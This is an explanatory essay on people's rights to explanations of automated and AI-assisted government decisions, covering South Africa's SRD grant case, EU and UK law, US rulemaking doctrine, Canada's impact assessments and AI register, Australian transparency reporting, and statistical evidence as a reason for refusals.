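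The judgment is not final. According to allAfrica, Twala gave the government permission to appeal because the case was complex and serious. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal heard the appeal on 25 August 2026. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that the government estimated that obeying the judgment would cost up to 139 billion rand a year, and that the judges asked whether the online system unfairly excludes people without phones or internet access. The court had not ruled by 25 November, when *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reported that the government was waiting for the ruling before finalising a permanent policy on income support. An appeal normally suspends a South African court's order, so applicants may not benefit from the changes Twala ordered in the meantime.

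The legal scholar Mark Gaffley argues in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that automated decisions are not inherently unlawful, but governments must monitor them to make sure they meet constitutional requirements. Twala's reasoning fits this view. He accepted that a grant system on this scale needs safeguards against fraud, and he let the agency keep asking applicants how much money they had received. But he rejected treating a bank's answer as conclusive.

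### Explanation rights in Europe

The right that the Austrian customer used applies mainly to decisions that software makes on its own and that have legal or similarly serious effects. A benefits office could say the right doesn't apply because its investigators make all the decisions and the software only suggests whom to investigate.

In 2023, the EU Court of Justice made that defence harder. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company, it held that producing a score can count as an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on the score. The claimant who scored 74 could argue that the office investigates everyone above 70, so the score decides who is investigated. She would also have to show that an investigation affects her seriously enough, which would be easier if the office stopped her payments. EU countries may restrict these rights for some purposes, such as preventing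 crime.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act avoids part of this problem because it also covers decisions that people make with help from software. It applies to most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including deciding who qualifies for public benefits. A person seriously affected by such a decision can ask the office to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This gives her a right to understand her case, but an office might claim to satisfy it without explaining how her facts produced a particular score.

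People may have to wait to use Article 86, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that amendments had moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the uses that Article 86 covers. The article is in a different chapter from those duties, so lawyers could argue that its date did not change. But it covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably be of little practical use until the rules on those systems apply.

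The AI Act also leaves a gap, because its definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. A household refused by a program like BOSCO might therefore have no right to an explanation under Article 86, even though such a program would be fairly easy to explain. Robodebt's averaging rule would probably have fallen into the same gap.

The UK has made automated decisions easier for public bodies to use. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced a general ban on important decisions by software alone with a general permission, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. These changes took effect in February 2026. An organisation that makes such a decision must give the person information about it and let her comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. She can still request meaningful information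 about the logic behind the decision. None of these safeguards applies if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. UK courts may take account of the Dun & Bradstreet ruling but do not have to follow it.

### Reasons for a regulation

US agencies must also give reasons when they make general rules. The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The Department of Transportation had required new cars to have either airbags or seat belts that fastened automatically. In 1981, its road safety agency withdrew the requirement because carmakers planned to fit belts that owners could easily detach, which would save few lives. The Supreme Court held that the withdrawal was unlawful. If detachable belts were the problem, the agency should at least have considered requiring airbags, but its explanation did not mention that option.

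Under *State Farm*, an agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". A court can overturn a regulation in four situations:

- The agency relied on factors that Congress did not want it to consider.
- It ignored an important part of the problem.
- Its explanation contradicts the evidence.
- Its explanation is too implausible to be a difference of opinion or the result of expertise.

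The court considers only the reasons the agency gave at the time, and government lawyers cannot offer better ones later. This is a duty to explain the design, or why the agency chose this rule rather than another. It doesn't entitle an individual driver or claimant to an explanation of her own case.

Four decades later, the same department planned to draft regulations with Gemini. Software could produce a document that meets every part of the *State Farm* test on paper. Agency heads have long signed explanations that junior staff wrote, and judges rarely ask who drafted them or question officials about their thinking. Using a language model should not by itself make a regulation unlawful if the evidence is real, the reasoning is sound, and the responsible official has read and accepted it.

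But a model can easily cause the failures that *State Farm* forbids. If it invented a study, the agency's explanation would lack evidence, and if asked to defend a chosen policy, it may leave out an alternative, as the road safety agency left out airbags. Agencies must also answer significant public comments. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court put an air pollution rule on hold because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably not properly answered a concern about whether the rule would still make sense if some states dropped out. A model that summarises 10,000 comments could omit one that the agency is legally required to answer.

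Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, proposes that agencies not use a model where checking its work would take as much effort as doing it themselves. A lawyer can check whether a draft correctly describes one court case much more easily than she can check whether it is consistent with every relevant case. Ascher is unsure whether summarising comments passes this test, and suggests trying the software on comments from past regulations and comparing its summaries with the agency's own. He also thinks agencies should generate no more text than their staff can properly review, which is hard to reconcile with producing drafts in 20 minutes.

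An accurate draft might still contain reasons that no official ever held. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the government said it wanted to add a citizenship question to the census to help enforce voting rights. The evidence showed that officials had decided to add the question first and looked for a justification afterwards. The Supreme Court rejected the explanation and said that agencies must offer "genuine justifications". An agency that chose a policy and then had software write the reasons for it would risk the same outcome if someone could prove it had done so.

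Such proof would be hard to find. In the census case, the Court had emails and testimony, which judges seldom see. The best evidence about a machine-written explanation might be the prompts, because they would show whether officials asked an open question or told the model what to conclude. Ascher recommends that the officials who review a draft also see the prompts behind it. But under the Department of Transportation's seven-day deletion rule, a judge may have only the finished text. Ascher does not say how courts should apply existing law to such text, and he regards his principles as good practice rather than rules judges could enforce.

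### How Canada scores a system's impact

Courts usually become involved after something has gone wrong. Canada tries to make departments explain their systems before using them. Under the federal directive on automated decisions, a department must complete an *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, an online questionnaire that works as follows:

1. The department answers questions about the project, the algorithm, the data and the decisions it will affect. Most answers earn a set number of risk points.
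2. It answers further questions about how it will reduce the risks, such as whom it has consulted and how it will test for bias.
3. The tool expresses the risk points as a percentage of the maximum. If the department has earned at least 80% of the points for reducing risk, the tool lowers its risk score by 15%.
4. The final score puts the system at one of four levels. Level I goes up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75% and Level IV up to 100%.

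The level then determines the department's duties. Software may make the decision on its own at Levels I and II, but a person has to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. At the lowest level, the department only has to give a general account of common results, while at higher levels it has to explain a refusal to the person it refused.

A few answers can therefore change what a department has to do. A system with a raw score of 55% would belong at Level III, but good answers about reducing risk would lower the score to about 47%, which is Level II. The department would then no longer need a person to make the final decision. Departments fill in the questionnaire themselves and know what each level would require of them, though that does not mean they cheat.

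*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the assessment for software that sorts visitor visa applications from outside Canada. The assessment had 65 questions about risk and 41 about reducing it. Only nine of the 65 asked for a long written answer. The immigration department rated the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", and the system was classified as Level II, meaning moderate impact. At this level, a department must arrange peer review, test for bias, carry out quarterly reviews, and give officials a way to override the system and applicants a way to seek redress.

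The department had some good arguments for a low rating. The software can approve only the eligibility part of an application, and it cannot refuse anyone. An officer still screens every applicant and makes the final decision. The department also kept its decision trees because they were easier to explain, although a peer review by Canada's National Research Council had recommended trying neural networks and other complex methods.

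Applicants gain little from that choice. The assessment says the algorithm is not difficult to interpret, but gives few details of the facts it uses or how it sorts applications, and many of the supporting documents are not public. Officers do not see the sorting rules or the system's analysis either. This should stop them from deferring to the software, but it also means that the officer who signs a refusal cannot tell the applicant whether the software sorted her application wrongly.

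### Applicants who compare refusal letters

Das and colleagues also collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration. They grouped the posts by topic and studied three groups specifically about visitor visas, which made up about 5% of the total. In one post, a traveller described a friend who had applied for a visa to change planes in Canada, with a layover of about four hours. The friend had reported having 1,500 Canadian dollars for the stay, but the refusal letter said that his assets were insufficient for his trip. The traveller asked other users, "Is this not enough?"

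The friend had received a reason, but he could not learn from it how much money would have been enough, or whether the officer had considered only the money for the layover. Other applicants had the same difficulty, and tried to work out the real criteria from one another's results. They advised people to show that they owned property or to include an employer's letter approving their leave. Some of this advice may have been right, but no one giving or receiving it could tell.

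People also guessed at how long they would wait. One user reported that the official processing time had risen from about 210 days to more than 390, and others used their own waiting times to predict when they would hear. For one pregnant woman who wanted her parents with her when the baby was born, a late approval might have been as bad as a refusal. The sorting software could affect such people without refusing them, because it helps determine how their applications move through the system. The assessment does not show how much this affects waiting times.

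The posts are weak evidence about the software itself. Applicants who post on Reddit are not typical, and those who were refused or waited a long time have more reason to post. Officers wrote the refusal letters, so vague reasons are at least partly a human failing that existed before the software. Still, the study shows that an assessment can be completed while the people it is supposed to protect remain almost completely ignorant.

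### What public registers tell people

Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in it. They came from 42 of the government's more than 200 organisations, and 86% were for internal use. The entries cover details such as a system's purpose, developer, users, data sources and results, but about a quarter do not specify the data. Many describe a system as efficient or reliable without mentioning that it could make mistakes, and few explain how staff learn to interpret its output.

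The study concludes that the register offers "visibility without contestability". This is a fair description, but the government also had the more modest aim of helping departments avoid building the same tool twice. A list can be useful for that purpose even if a refused applicant learns nothing about her case from it. It can also help journalists, lawyers and members of parliament learn which systems exist and decide which to ask about.

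Australian government agencies often fail to provide even that much. In October 2025, the country's Information Commissioner searched the websites of 23 federal agencies to see whether they told the public about automated decisions, which the law allowed all 23 to make. The Commissioner's office published the results in *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*.

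According to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*, only four agencies said they used automation to make decisions. Another nine mentioned it without confirming they used it, and ten did not mention it. None had published a policy on when and how it would automate decisions, so the report did not recognise any agency as an example of better practice. More than two years earlier, the royal commission on Robodebt had recommended that agencies explain their automated processes on their websites in plain language.

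The 19 agencies were not necessarily hiding anything, because an agency with permission to automate decisions may not have done so. The Commissioner found outside evidence that two of them probably used automation, but nobody could determine from public information whether the other 17 did. One of the two had published a statement that it did not use AI without human oversight, yet its online portal calculated fees automatically. Both could be true if the calculator was ordinary software rather than AI, but the statement would probably mislead readers. The report therefore asks agencies to disclose every kind of automated decision, from simple calculators to machine learning.

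Mondaq, a legal commentary website, describes a further duty that starts on 10 December 2026. Organisations covered by Australia's privacy law, including federal agencies, will have to state in their privacy policies which kinds of decision a computer program makes or substantially shapes, if those decisions significantly affect people. They will also have to list the kinds of personal information involved. This should help people find out that software played a part. But a privacy policy is the same for everyone, so people cannot learn from it why an agency refused one person and accepted another.

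To contest a refusal, a person has to know that software was involved, the reason for the result, and who can change it. Registers and privacy policies can show that software was involved. Canada's assessments record that a way to seek redress exists, which helps a person find out who can change the result. None of these documents explains why a particular person was refused. That explanation has to come from the decision letter or from a right like the one in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

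### A low error rate as a reason

Supporters of measurement could reply that an office gives people a reason when it proves that its system is accurate. Suppose the office refuses 10,000 claims a year, and careful checks of a random sample show that 2% of the refusals are wrong. It could tell every refused claimant that there is a 98% chance her refusal is correct, which few human officials could honestly say.

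The letter would be true, and it would give the public a good reason to keep the system. But about 200 of the people who received it would have been entitled to the money. Their letters would be identical to the other 9,800, so they couldn't discover the mistake by reading them. If the office instead told a claimant that it had refused her because her savings were above the limit, she could check that against her bank statement. Reasons of this kind may also reduce the error rate, because the people who know the facts best can correct mistakes.

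Philosophers of law discuss the same difficulty with an example from L. Jonathan Cohen's 1977 book *The Probable and the Provable*. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, but only 499 paid. If the organisers sue one spectator at random, there is a 50.1% chance that he got in without paying. That would be enough if a civil court only needed to find the claim more likely than not, yet most people think it would be unjust to make him pay. If 980 spectators hadn't paid, the organisers would be less likely to sue someone who had, but some of the objection would remain.

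David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher offered an explanation in a 2012 article. Ordinary evidence is *sensitive*, meaning that it would probably have been different if the truth had been different. A ticket inspector who reported seeing the man climb the fence would probably not have done so if the man had bought a ticket. But the number of unpaid seats would have been almost the same either way. The office's 2% is also insensitive, since it would hardly change if one claimant's refusal were wrong.

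All evidence is uncertain, but that is a weak defence of relying on the statistic, because the claimant can challenge other evidence. She can question an inspector who might have bad eyesight, or produce the right record if the office's record of her savings belongs to someone with the same name. A better defence is that the score, unlike the error rate, depends on her own facts, such as whether her earnings are steady. This helps the office only if it can tell her so, and then it is giving her a reason drawn from her case instead of relying on the statistic.

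Statistics can also support a person who objects to a decision. A claimant with irregular hours could point to the benefits model's poor record for people like her and demand that someone review her file. But she belongs to many groups, and the model might do badly for people with irregular hours, well for people her age and moderately well for people in her town. There is no way to calculate which of these figures describes her best.

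The argument for statistics is strongest where there is no individual mistake to find. Someone who loses a fair visa lottery has a complete reason once she has proof that the draw was honest. The tenant who applied for a hardship grant is in a harder position, because the city refused her on the basis of a prediction. When it decided, there was no fact about whether she would lose her home that either side could check. Evidence that the model predicts well is a large part of what the city can honestly offer her. But she can still ask which of her circumstances counted against her, because the city might have treated a temporary job as permanent or given weight to something it ought to ignore.

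To give the tenant that answer, the city might have to choose the readable model, which is less accurate, and the extra households it missed would never learn that this was why they got no grant. The city could reduce this conflict by keeping the opaque model and setting aside part of the budget for appeals. An official would decide each appeal from new evidence, without seeing the score. The tenant would get a decision with reasons she could dispute, though she still wouldn't learn why she scored 38. The city could also count how often the official disagreed with the model.
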